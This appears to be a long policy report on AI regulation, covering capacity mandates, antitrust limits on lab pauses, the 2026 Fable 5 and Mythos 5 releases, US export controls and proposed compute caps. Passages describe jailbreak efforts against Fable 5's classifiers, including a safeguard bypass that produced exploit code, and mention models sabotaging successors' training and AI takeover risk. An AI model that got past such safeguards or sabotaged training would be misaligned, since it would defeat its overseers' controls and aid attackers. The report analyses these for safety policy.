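A quota makes this kind of foreclosure easier to disguise. A company that has to halve its total token sales could supply its own product in full and blame the quota for cutting off rivals. Regulators could prevent this by requiring the same percentage cut for the company's own product and its rivals. Restricting a model to selected customers has a similar effect on rivals, but Besanson accepts that it can be justified when wider access would endanger other people. Capping the capability of models that companies may build would limit the tier gap by preventing much stronger private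 models. If the cap applied only to general release, it could widen the gap, because selected partners could get models that nobody else may buy.

### Requiring capacity

A regulator can require a monopolist to build more capacity instead of capping its price. *Regulating a Monopolist through Capacity Control* (Zou, 2026) studies a regulator that can set a minimum capacity but not the price or output. Similar rules already exist outside AI. When Alaska and Hawaiian Airlines merged, they agreed to keep at least 90% of their earlier flights or seats on certain routes, but made no promise about the number of passengers.

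A minimum capacity requirement works because the cost of capacity no longer affects output once the firm has paid it. In an invented example, a monopolist can sell *Q* billion tokens a day at a price of 20 − *Q*/10 dollars per million, and capacity costs $4 per million tokens. The regulator doesn't know the firm's running cost and requires capacity for 60 billion tokens a day.

| Running cost per million tokens | Output without the rule | Capacity with the rule | Output with the rule |
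|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 70 billion | 70 billion | 70 billion |
| $6 | 50 billion | 60 billion | 60 billion |
| $10 | 30 billion | 60 billion | 50 billion |

The highest-cost firm leaves capacity for 10 billion tokens idle, but it sells far more than it would without the rule. The regulator can't excuse it from building the unused part, because a lower-cost firm could then claim to have high costs and build less too. Zou shows that, under certain conditions on demand and costs, a single minimum is the best rule even if it leaves some capacity idle. But if the minimum is too high, firms leave the market. In the example, the highest-cost firm would lose money if it had to install capacity for 65 billion tokens.

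Zou then adds either a subsidy for capacity or a fee for entering the market. The best subsidy goes to low-cost firms that build more than the minimum. High-cost firms receive nothing and may still have idle capacity. The subsidy can't replace the minimum, because without a minimum some firms would build too little.

An entry fee raises money and can keep out the least efficient firms, but a higher minimum reduces the fee that firms can afford. The regulator therefore has to set the two together. With a minimum of 60 billion tokens, the firm with the highest costs in the example earns $10,000 a day, so it could pay a fee of at most that much. If the minimum were 55 billion, it could pay up to $30,000.

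Zou's model isn't about AI and leaves out misuse and quality. Extra output is a benefit in the model, but extra use of a dangerous AI model could do harm. A company could also meet a capacity rule with slow machines or a weak AI model. For AI, the closest rule is a minimum allocation of compute to outside customers. If auditors counted the chips set aside for customers and not the tokens sold, a company could comply with idle chips. Those chips would be pure waste in Zou's model, but they would help a plan to slow AI research because the company couldn't use them for research.

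### When laboratories agree on limits among themselves

US competition law treats an agreement between rivals differently from a rule the government imposes. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually apply the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits against its harms. But they condemn some agreements automatically, or "per se", such as those to fix prices, divide customers or limit output.

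In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) says a joint pause in development could be automatically illegal. Even under the rule of reason, a court might reject safety as a defence. In 1978, an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work, and the court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. Felstead thinks courts might be more lenient about catastrophic AI risks, which fall mostly on people who aren't party to any sale, but companies would face years of litigation before they found out.

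The legal risk depends on how much the laboratories commit to. If each one decides for itself whether to pause after a failed safety test, there is no agreement to prosecute. Each could instead sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would pause the others if one laboratory failed. This arrangement is easier to defend than a direct pact but still resembles one. A formal pact to pause is the riskiest. Felstead points out that the features that would make it effective, such as verification and penalties for breaking it, would also help prove an illegal agreement.

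A common safety standard leaves more room for competition than a joint limit. Suppose all laboratories agree to test whether a model can escape from a sandbox and to publish the results. Each can still choose its own price, volume and release date, and one that builds a safer model sooner can sell it sooner. If they instead agree not to release any model before June, a company gains nothing from being ready in March. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* similarly distinguishes between investing jointly in safety research while each company sets its own development schedule and deciding collectively to slow down.

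The table applies these distinctions to possible agreements. It is a rough guide, since the details of an agreement could change the outcome.

| Agreement | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Sharing technical warnings about attacks | Low, if companies don't share prices or business plans |
| A common safety test, with each company deciding when to release | Fairly low, if new firms can take the test on equal terms |
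| A common auditor that can pause several companies | Uncertain |
| A joint capability cap or release date | High |
| A joint price floor or sales quota | Very high |

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition. It allows an exception if an agreement brings technical or economic benefits, gives consumers a fair share of them, restricts no more than necessary and doesn't eliminate competition. Huijts, of the law firm Geradin Partners, thinks that carefully structured talks on common safety standards may be lawful if they don't stop other firms from entering or expanding. Coordination to limit output or protect established companies would be much harder to justify. Huijts adds that the EU's AI Act generally doesn't cover internal research models, so laboratories couldn't easily defend a joint pause on such models by saying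 the Act required it.

A US lawsuit may test whether AI companies can legally agree to slow development. On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of their products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports. Amodei had written that some safety talks would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman then said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. The plaintiffs present this as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake. They still have to prove that the companies made an agreement. *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* (Asianet Newsable) reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, had confirmed talks with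 Anthropic and Google DeepMind but said that they needed no waiver.

Current and former antitrust officials also doubt that ordinary safety work needs an exemption. Mondaq quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety and security. The department and the FTC similarly said in 2014 that companies could generally share technical information about cybersecurity threats. That statement doesn't settle whether laboratories may coordinate their pace of development or release dates. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) reports that the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and asked for views on new ones in February 2026.

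Uncertainty about antitrust law can deter even cooperation that is probably legal. Just Security reports that, because of antitrust concerns, members of the Frontier Model Forum had not discussed how to counter distillation. The article supports a bipartisan bill, introduced in July 2026, that would protect companies that share information or coordinate delays to deal with listed risks such as biological weapons or loss of control. (Its writers advised the bill's sponsors on it.) Companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and only to address those risks, and notify the Justice Department before any joint delay. The department could still ask a court to stop them. As the article describes it, the bill wouldn't protect agreements on price.

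Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop at set capability thresholds, because obeying it would not be a conspiracy. By the same reasoning, laboratories could comply with a price floor or quota set by Congress without agreeing on it among themselves. That would settle the antitrust problem, but the floor or quota could still raise their profits as much as a private agreement would.

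## What happened when limits and access controls were used together?

The nearest evidence on combined controls comes from narrower measures taken in 2026, because Congress has not passed a law that makes laboratories stop at a set level of capability. Anthropic sold one version of a model to everybody and another to vetted organisations. The US government made the company withdraw both for almost three weeks. The government also let China buy advanced chips, subject to a performance ceiling, a volume limit and a 25% charge.

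Nobody designed these measures as experiments. Measuring how two controls work together requires four comparable groups: one with neither control, one with only the first, one with only the second and one with both. None of the three cases has such groups. The records show who lost access, for how long and at what price, but any claim about the harm prevented is an inference.

| Case | Limit on capability | Access control | Price |
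|---|---|---|---|
| Fable and Mythos | A weaker model answers risky requests | Vetting for the less restricted version | The same for both versions |
| US action of June 2026 | None on building models | Licences for foreign users, and government-approved customers | No charge |
| Chips for China | A ceiling on chip performance | A volume limit and checks on buyers | A 25% tariff |

### One model in two versions

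In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to a small group of cyber defenders and companies that run critical software, through its Project Glasswing programme. On 9 June it released a successor in two versions, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it describes as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, while Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners. By then there were roughly 200 partners in more than 15 countries, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*.

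Fable 5 relies on classifiers, separate AI systems that detect risky requests. When they detect a request related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user. Mythos 5 lacks the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones, so that the biologists would gain capabilities only in their own field.

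The switch to Opus 4.8 works like a capability cap that covers only certain subjects and customers. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*, Mythos 5 scored 78% on ExploitBench, a test of cyberattack skills, and Opus 4.8 scored 40%. A Fable 5 customer who asks for help with an attack therefore gets, at best, a model with about half of Mythos 5's score. But the arrangement does not limit what Anthropic may build, and the company released two stronger versions of Fable by November.

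Price did not separate the two groups, because both versions cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. That was twice the price of Opus 4.8 but less than half that of Mythos Preview. In September, Anthropic kept that base price for Fable 5.1 but cut the charge for reusing already processed text by 75%, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic then cut the base price by a fifth with Fable 5.2, whereas a capability-gated tax would have raised prices.

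Anthropic also set quotas, but to ration scarce computing capacity. At launch, subscribers could use Fable 5 at no extra cost until 22 June, and would then have to buy usage credits. When the model returned in July after the government's order, subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it for a week before the credits applied. Standard seats on some business plans did not include Fable 5 or Fable 5.1, so employees could use them only if their organisation had turned on paid credits. These limits applied regardless of what people used the models for.

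The evidence that the safeguards work comes mostly from tests before release. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours in a paid search for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities, and found none. Another tester sent Fable 5 single requests for help with cyberattacks, some disguised using 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and the model complied with none. However, AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test. Anthropic also reported that the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of cyberattack tasks, but nobody in that test was trying to evade the classifiers.

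Some honest users got weaker answers because of this protection. The classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but that figure doesn't separate attackers from everybody else. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block some harmless requests. Biologists were affected most, because most requests about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8.

One of Anthropic's tests shows why a narrower rule is difficult. Models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the outer shell of a virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapy. Mythos-class models, which Anthropic had not trained for the task, did better than specialised protein models. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, so a classifier can't separate good requests from bad ones by subject alone.

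Anthropic has since loosened part of the restriction. It says flagged biology requests now go to the newer Opus 5, while cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8. Security teams and life scientists can apply for fewer restrictions through two verification programmes, which Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* also lists as the way to get that model's advanced abilities. For both versions, Anthropic began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests. It later announced an alternative that runs automated monitoring on data stored in the customer's own systems.

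OpenAI sorts customers in a similar way. In mid-2026 it offered GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, a version with more precise safeguards for verified defenders, and a more permissive model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for specialised work. By late November it was running a programme called Daybreak with two levels of approval, Blue and Red. The table gives the main rules for three OpenAI models.

| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
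|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

The more capable the model, the harder it is to get access with fewer refusals. Adults can apply for Blue as individuals, but Red is only for businesses and other organisations. The extra permissions are off by default, so an approved organisation must also switch them on. Customers may not resell access or build it into products for outsiders, which would prevent resale if OpenAI can enforce the ban. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval, so money alone should not get an attacker access. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often its reviewers approve an attacker or reject a defender.

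Neither company has tested the two parts of its system separately. They could do so by giving similar groups of professional hackers Fable 5 without safeguards, Fable 5 with safeguards, or Opus 4.8 alone, and counting how many in each group completed an attack. The pre-release results show that the safeguards resisted most known tricks, but only argument supports the claim that they reduced real attacks.

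### The government's order of June 2026

A week before Anthropic released the two models, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directed agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. The head of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of cyber ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with the government to choose those partners. The order uses a capability threshold to trigger early government access, not to ban models, and it explicitly creates no mandatory licensing requirement.

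The government turned to compulsory measures long before the framework was due.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump orders a voluntary framework |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts foreign access, and Anthropic suspends both models for everyone |
| 26 June | The department lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to selected partners |
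| 30 June | The department lifts its controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter of 12 June barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The Atlantic Council, a think tank, says the company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply.

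The rule applied to foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for all customers that evening. Any quota or tax that depends on who or where the customer is could run into the same problem.

The government said it was concerned that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries might use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Reuters, in the Miami Herald, 2026). Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort", used only after officials had pleaded with Anthropic for hours to cooperate, according to the Atlantic Council.

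Anthropic's main objection was that other models could do the same thing. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all identified the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could also write the exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. If they are right, the order restricted one model while others that could do the same thing stayed available.

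Anthropic had a strong interest in that result, and the comparison covers only what the Amazon researchers reported. It can't rule out that someone could have extended their method to abilities that only Fable 5 had. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities, and that the government's testing centre, CAISI, found both the old and new safeguards extremely strong. The government has not published evidence to the contrary.

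The objections about process are easier to assess. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said that it had received only verbal evidence. It argued that no company can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so a rule of withdrawing models over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all releases if it applied to every company. Anthropic still supports letting the government block unsafe releases under a transparent process set by statute.

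Four members of Congress from both parties pressed the department on the same points in a *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked whether it had tested all models by the same standard, including open-weight ones, whether it had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first, and whether it had followed the review and public-notice procedure for controls on emerging technologies. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that there had been no review by other agencies and that none was required.

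The Atlantic Council adds that export controls normally target a defined use, such as developing a weapon, but this order covered a whole service. It wants the government to publish criteria for such orders and let emergency orders expire.

The Commerce Department restored access in stages. On 26 June it let some US organisations use Mythos 5, but Lutnick reserved the right to change which ones at any time, as Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). When the department lifted the controls four days later, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 would remain limited to approved US organisations. The agreement was private, so other companies can't use it as a guide.

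Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The company acknowledges that the classifier interrupts harmless coding and debugging work more often, but gives no figure. Foreign defenders in the Glasswing programme waited longest for access to Mythos 5, the less restricted model. Anthropic was still discussing their access with the government on 30 June, so they went without the model even after Fable 5 was back on sale worldwide.

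Two White House offices asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to approved partners at first, and OpenAI agreed. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before release. The preview began on 26 June with 20 partners, whom the government approved "customer by customer", according to a staff memo quoted by Quartz (2026). The government cleared the model for release on 9 July after further tests by CAISI and meetings with company experts, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports.

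In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected that this kind of process keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and other users and shouldn't become the default. In OpenAI's tests, the model could identify flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but didn't produce a complete working attack without human help. OpenAI still chose a gradual release because such tests can't cover every way of using a model. The public got access 13 days after the first partners. The case is weak evidence of how companies would respond to a purely voluntary request, because OpenAI had just seen the government force a rival's models off the market.

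The June measures showed that a government can restrict a finished model within a few hours. They can't show whether the restriction prevented attacks. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days before the suspension, too short for a useful comparison, and attackers could keep using Anthropic's other models throughout. The order put no limit on training, so it tested a control on access without a cap on what Anthropic could build next.

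### Selling advanced chips to China

American policy on chip exports to China combines a performance ceiling, a volume limit and a charge. It indirectly restricts AI capability and use, because chips determine how large a model a company can train and how many customers it can serve.

The United States began restricting the sale of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip there in exchange for a 25% fee to the government, according to JD Supra. The Commerce Department put this into practice on 15 January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials previously presumed they would refuse a licence, but now consider each application individually if the chip and the buyer meet certain conditions.

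| Type of control | Main terms |
|---|---|
| Performance ceiling | Total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second |
| Volume limit | At most half the processing performance shipped to US customers in the same product |
| Priority for US customers | No export that would delay an American order |
| Vetting | No military users, and a list of remote users in China and six other countries |
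| Inspection | Tests by an independent US laboratory before export |
| Charge | A 25% tariff |

Total processing performance combines a chip's speed with the number of bits in each operation. The ceiling allows the H200 and AMD's similar MI325X, but not Nvidia's later Blackwell chips. By November 2026 the H200 was two generations behind Nvidia's leading Rubin family. The gap between allowed chips and leading ones will widen as new chips appear, unless officials raise the ceiling.

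The volume limit caps exports of each chip to China and Macau at half the number shipped to customers in the United States. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers since the chip's launch, exports could total 500,000, and another 200,000 American sales would allow 100,000 more. The limit therefore keeps China's supply of each chip below that of the United States without capping the total computing power China gets.

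The vetting rules also cover models trained on the chips. If a buyer rents out the chips as a cloud service, the exporter must confirm that nobody will transfer the parameters of models trained on them to undisclosed users without permission. Taken literally, this would stop a Chinese cloud customer from publishing an open-weight model trained on such chips, although American officials would find it hard to enforce.

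The tariff comes from a separate presidential proclamation on chips that enter the United States on their way to foreign customers (Mayer Brown, 2026). TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan and ships them to the United States, where customs collects the 25% tariff before they go on to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. The Chinese government was reportedly worried that chips passing through American territory could contain hidden vulnerabilities, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. The tariff may therefore have discouraged purchases for a reason unrelated to its size.

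Sales began slowly. By mid-May the United States had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but none had received any, according to Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). Several large internet companies later obtained about 10,000 each. In the quarter ending 25 October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-family chips to China. That family includes the H200, but Nvidia gave no separate figure for it, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The 25% tariff on those sales would have raised at most $600 million.

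Then, on 17 November, Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had no plans to resume, without explaining why. Beijing had restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to the Reuters report in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

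The 75,000-chip limit didn't hold back companies that had received only 10,000. It is unknown whether the tariff or the 50% limit held anyone back, because Beijing's own restrictions hid how many chips Chinese companies would otherwise have bought. The performance ceiling did block some trade. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reported that Nvidia had asked to sell Blackwell chips to China but never got permission.

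The policy's strategic aim did not get a fair test either. Tom's Hardware reported that American officials had come to see H200 sales as a way to slow China's move to domestic chips, which the earlier bans had accelerated, while keeping the best American chips out of reach. That could work only if Chinese companies bought H200s in place of domestic chips, which price and quota controls could not make them do. Chinese regulators considered requiring companies to buy domestic chips as a condition of importing American ones.

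Chinese companies could also use American chips by renting time on them in other countries. New US rules on 16 November barred advanced American chips from foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers remotely. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rules might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia expected no loss, because other buyers were waiting for the chips.

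Licensed sales to China of $2.4 billion a quarter would come to $9.6 billion a year, and the Jefferies forecast is about 4.6 to 6.5 times as large. This suggests that remote access was the bigger channel, but the forecast doesn't measure evasion, because renting the chips did not necessarily break any earlier rule and the affected data centres may also serve customers from other countries. The US government is investigating possible chip smuggling to China, but the number of chips involved is unknown.

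The January and November rules should complement each other, because a ceiling on the chips that China may import achieves little if Chinese companies can rent stronger ones abroad, and they have little need to rent if they can import the same chips freely. In early December, the November rules were less than three weeks old, too recent for sales data to confirm this.

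## How could a regulator combine them?

The US measures of 2026 came one at a time, and none limited what American laboratories could build. Five published designs would limit capability or computation, and most would also affect who can use the resulting models. Nobody has tried any of these designs, so most of the figures below come from the proposals or from invented examples.

### A research cap with two taxes

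felipecalerof matches each control to the place where a harm arises. Loss of control and catastrophic misuse stem from rapid progress inside laboratories, so the scheme limits the computation they use for research. Mass unemployment would stem from widespread use of capable models, so the scheme taxes use. It has four parts:

- a hard cap on the computation each company may use for research in a year
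- a tax on research computation below that cap, with a rate that rises as the company approaches it
- a cap on the computation in any single training run
- a capability-gated tax on customers' use.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company pays no tax on its first 100 units of research computation, 20% of the cost on the next 50 and 60% on the 50 after that. It may not use more than 200 units. If a unit costs $10 million, a company that uses 180 units pays $1.8 billion for computation and $280 million in tax. A small company that uses 80 units pays no tax.

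The cap on training runs backs up the cap on research computation. felipecalerof cites an estimate, for one company in one year, that final training runs take about a tenth of research computation. If a regulator capped only research computation, that company could give up experiments and put its whole allowance into a single run about ten times the usual size. A training cap alone would let it keep running the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

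A company could raise its research cap by getting approval for a safety case, a documented argument that it can manage faster progress. Safety research would then pay off commercially, as it would under Pachocki's proposal.

The tax on use frees chips, and the research cap also stops a seller from moving all of them into research. The seller may instead cut its price to find more customers, which would undo part of the tax's effect.

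### Overhang and the timing of a slowdown

felipecalerof prefers a gradual slowdown to a short pause because time is worth more at some levels of capability than at others. In a "critical window" just below a dangerous level, researchers can study the problem in real models, and governments have seen enough to act. A pause that comes too early uses up time when nobody yet knows what to prepare for. It also creates overhang.

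Suppose capability rises by one point a month, and the critical window runs from 6 to 12 points. A six-month pause begins at zero. When it ends, developers use what they accumulated during the pause and advance by 1.5 points a month until they leave the window. The table compares the pause with a rule that halves the pace inside the window.

| Policy | Enters the window | Leaves the window | Time inside |
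|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Month 6 | Month 12 | 6 months |
| Six-month pause at the start | Month 10 | Month 14 | 4 months |
| Half speed inside the window | Month 6 | Month 18 | 12 months |

The pause delays the dangerous level by two months, but developers spend less time in the window because they catch up afterwards. If they instead resumed at one point a month, they would spend the usual six months there.

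The slower pace also creates overhang. By month 18, developers in the example could have reached 18 points instead of 12, so a company that broke the rule would gain a lot. As in Sytsma's model, falling costs also let more organisations reach the permitted level and go past it.

A steadily rising cap relieves some of this pressure. A tax does so without any decision by the regulator, because companies will pay more for research computation as it becomes more productive. However, the tax then slows them less. felipecalerof adds that a cap lasting several years might reduce demand for chips and so slow their improvement, which would make the overhang grow less than expected. A full pause could still be better if the danger would arrive without warning, or if preparations would take longer than even slow progress allows.

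### How companies could evade the research cap

The laboratory that owed $280 million could split into two affiliates with 90 units each and owe nothing, so a regulator would have to add up the units of related companies. The laboratory could also record research as inference. felipecalerof suggests a rough check by subtracting inference from all the computation the company owns, but this fails if the inference figure is false. A big training run is harder to disguise, which is another reason for the backstop.

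Some work is hard to classify even when a company is honest. A model that writes practice problems is doing inference, but its successor may train on them. felipecalerof would count any computation a company controls if the output helps its research. The rule also restrains only companies near the cap, so those behind them would catch up, and published research would still spread.

The argument for the tax on use is weaker because it assumes that stronger models are more likely to replace workers than to help them. felipecalerof would check this before setting the tax, because a flat rate would be better if job losses depended on total use, and no tax would be needed if there were no job losses. Firms would also switch to open-weight models if the rate were too high.

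### Minimum shares for customers and safety research

Lifland and colleagues would use quotas rather than a tax on research. A company would have to devote at least 70% of its computation to outside customers and at least 25% to safety research, leaving at most 5% for improving capabilities.

A company might pass off capability research as safety research. Lifland and colleagues would discourage this by requiring it to publish the results and code from all work in the safety share, apart from approved exceptions such as code that reveals a model's architecture. A company that did capability research there would bear the full cost but share the benefit with its rivals.

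A company may keep its best methods out of safety experiments if it fears that publication will leak them. Lifland and colleagues would therefore start with a safety minimum of about 5%, adjust the publication rules until the work was useful, and then raise the minimum to 25%. In their forecasts, they assume that the published work still helps capabilities as much as another 5% of computation would.

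Larsen and Dean describe how auditors could check such shares. A company would log each job's chip-hours, user and chip type, and details such as the model or data involved. People and AI systems would then sort the jobs. Work that improves capabilities would count as capability research, even if it also improved safety. The company would convert hours on different chips into a common unit and publish its totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to verify.

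In their example, capability research falls from 66% of computation to 20%, counting customer use that also supplies training data, and the customers' share rises to 51%. Customers gain because a chip can't serve them and run experiments at the same time.

In the invented market for Model M, suppose the extra chips let sellers supply 60 billion more tokens a day at every price. The price falls from $10 to $7 per million tokens, and daily use rises from 100 billion to 130 billion. The rule slows the next model and makes the current one cheaper. A token tax, by contrast, makes the current model more expensive and may free chips for research. Attackers also benefit from the lower price under the rule, so a regulator worried about misuse would need to add vetting.

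Progress might slow less than the cut in research suggests. ChinaTalk points out that each step up in capability takes a multiple of the computation before it. If each step took three times as much research computation as the last, a cut from 66% to 20% would set a company back by little more than one step. Growth could also offset the cut. If the company's total computation grew to 3.3 times its original size, research at 20% would get as many chips as it once got at 66%. To keep research restrained, a regulator would therefore have to lower the percentage limit over time or add a fixed limit like felipecalerof's.

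The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, would use similar reallocation only if automated AI research crossed a threshold of serious risk. Companies would then have a reason to move resources into serving customers, building applications or making automated research safer. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want any intervention to slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. A minimum share for customers meets that condition, unlike a tax on use.

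### Can auditors verify the shares?

Larsen and Dean consider their basic audit too weak to catch a company determined to cheat, which could run research on outside machines or misclassify capability work. They argue that further measures could hold the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all computation, a company reporting 20% for capability research might be using 26%. An error that size would exceed the entire 5% that Lifland and colleagues leave for such work.

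The published reports would describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects outside capability research, with larger projects more likely to appear. If a tenth of the computation used outside capability research were disguised capability work, the sample would have a 96% chance of including some. Detection would also depend on how well readers could recognise it. If they recognised only one disguised project in five, the chance of detection would drop to 45%.

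Auditors also need access that a company can't withdraw. One reader commented on the AI Futures Project blog, where Lifland and colleagues published their plan, that evaluators now get employee-level access only if the company consents. A company could cooperate until an audit threatened to delay its training. Another reader contrasted this with bank examiners, who have a legal right to access.

The plan may also lack a legal basis. Lifland and colleagues think the US government could impose it with little preparation. A commenter replied that no statute mentions shares of computation, and that a new law and its rules would take four to six years. Others pointed out that Congress has passed emergency laws within days and that the government restricted models in 2026. But those restrictions covered who could use finished models, so they are a weak precedent for controlling a company's research.

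### Delays and risk limits

Instead of the two minimums, Lifland and colleagues would accept a nine-month wait before a company uses a new model for AI research. The wait has little effect when models improve slowly and a large effect when they improve fast. If a model's usefulness for research doubles every 18 months, a nine-month-old model is about 71% as useful as a new one. If it doubles every three months, the old model is 12.5% as useful.

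The delay would also let customers use most models before the laboratory used them for research, and postpone when a model could sabotage the training of its successor. One commenter on the plan objected that developers keep adjusting their models, so it is hard to say when training ends. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, doubts a related proposal to require three to nine months of public use first. Customers may never discover what a model would do with access to a laboratory's research tools and training systems.

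Lifland and colleagues also think that constant percentages provide most of their extra time while models are still fairly weak, when it is less useful, and don't reward a company for choosing a safer method. The plan would therefore eventually move to a limit on risk itself. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an irreversible AI takeover, and the government would cap it at, for example, 1% a month.

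If three companies each ran a 1% risk of AI takeover every month, the combined risk would reach about 40% in 17 months. Lifland and colleagues think the United States could hold the total risk to roughly that level by acting alone, compared with 75% at full speed. They acknowledge that 1% is enormously high compared with aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. These percentages are illustrative. Nobody can check an assessor's estimate against past takeovers, and companies would press for low estimates. A hostile government could also punish a company through a subjective estimate more easily than through a percentage that applies to everyone.

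### A ceiling on capability and a limit on access

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, set limits on models and their users instead of on computation. Their framework has two inequalities:

C ≤ Cₘₐₓ

X ≤ B(C, A, D, S)

C is a system's capability, and Cₘₐₓ is the highest capability anyone may build or deploy. X is the breadth of access, from 0 (no access) to 1 (anonymous downloads), and B is the greatest breadth allowed. B must not increase when capability, autonomy (A) or the possible consequences in the system's field (D) increase, and it must not decrease when demonstrated safety (S) increases. B is zero when C reaches Cₘₐₓ.

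The paper gives no formula for B, but a simple invented one, B = S × (1 − C/10), shows how it could work. This version sets Cₘₐₓ at 10 and leaves out autonomy and field. A fully safe system with a capability of 4 would be allowed a breadth of up to 0.6, and one with a capability of 8 would be allowed up to 0.2. If the more capable system had shown only half the required safety, its limit would drop to 0.1.

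Systems would fall into three tiers. Anyone could download models meant for learning. Models for research and development would require registration and identity checks that tighten with capability. Only vetted organisations could use frontier models, through a hosted service that logs access. A system would go into the highest tier that any of its ratings indicates, so a moderately capable agent that can act alone for long periods may end up in the frontier tier.

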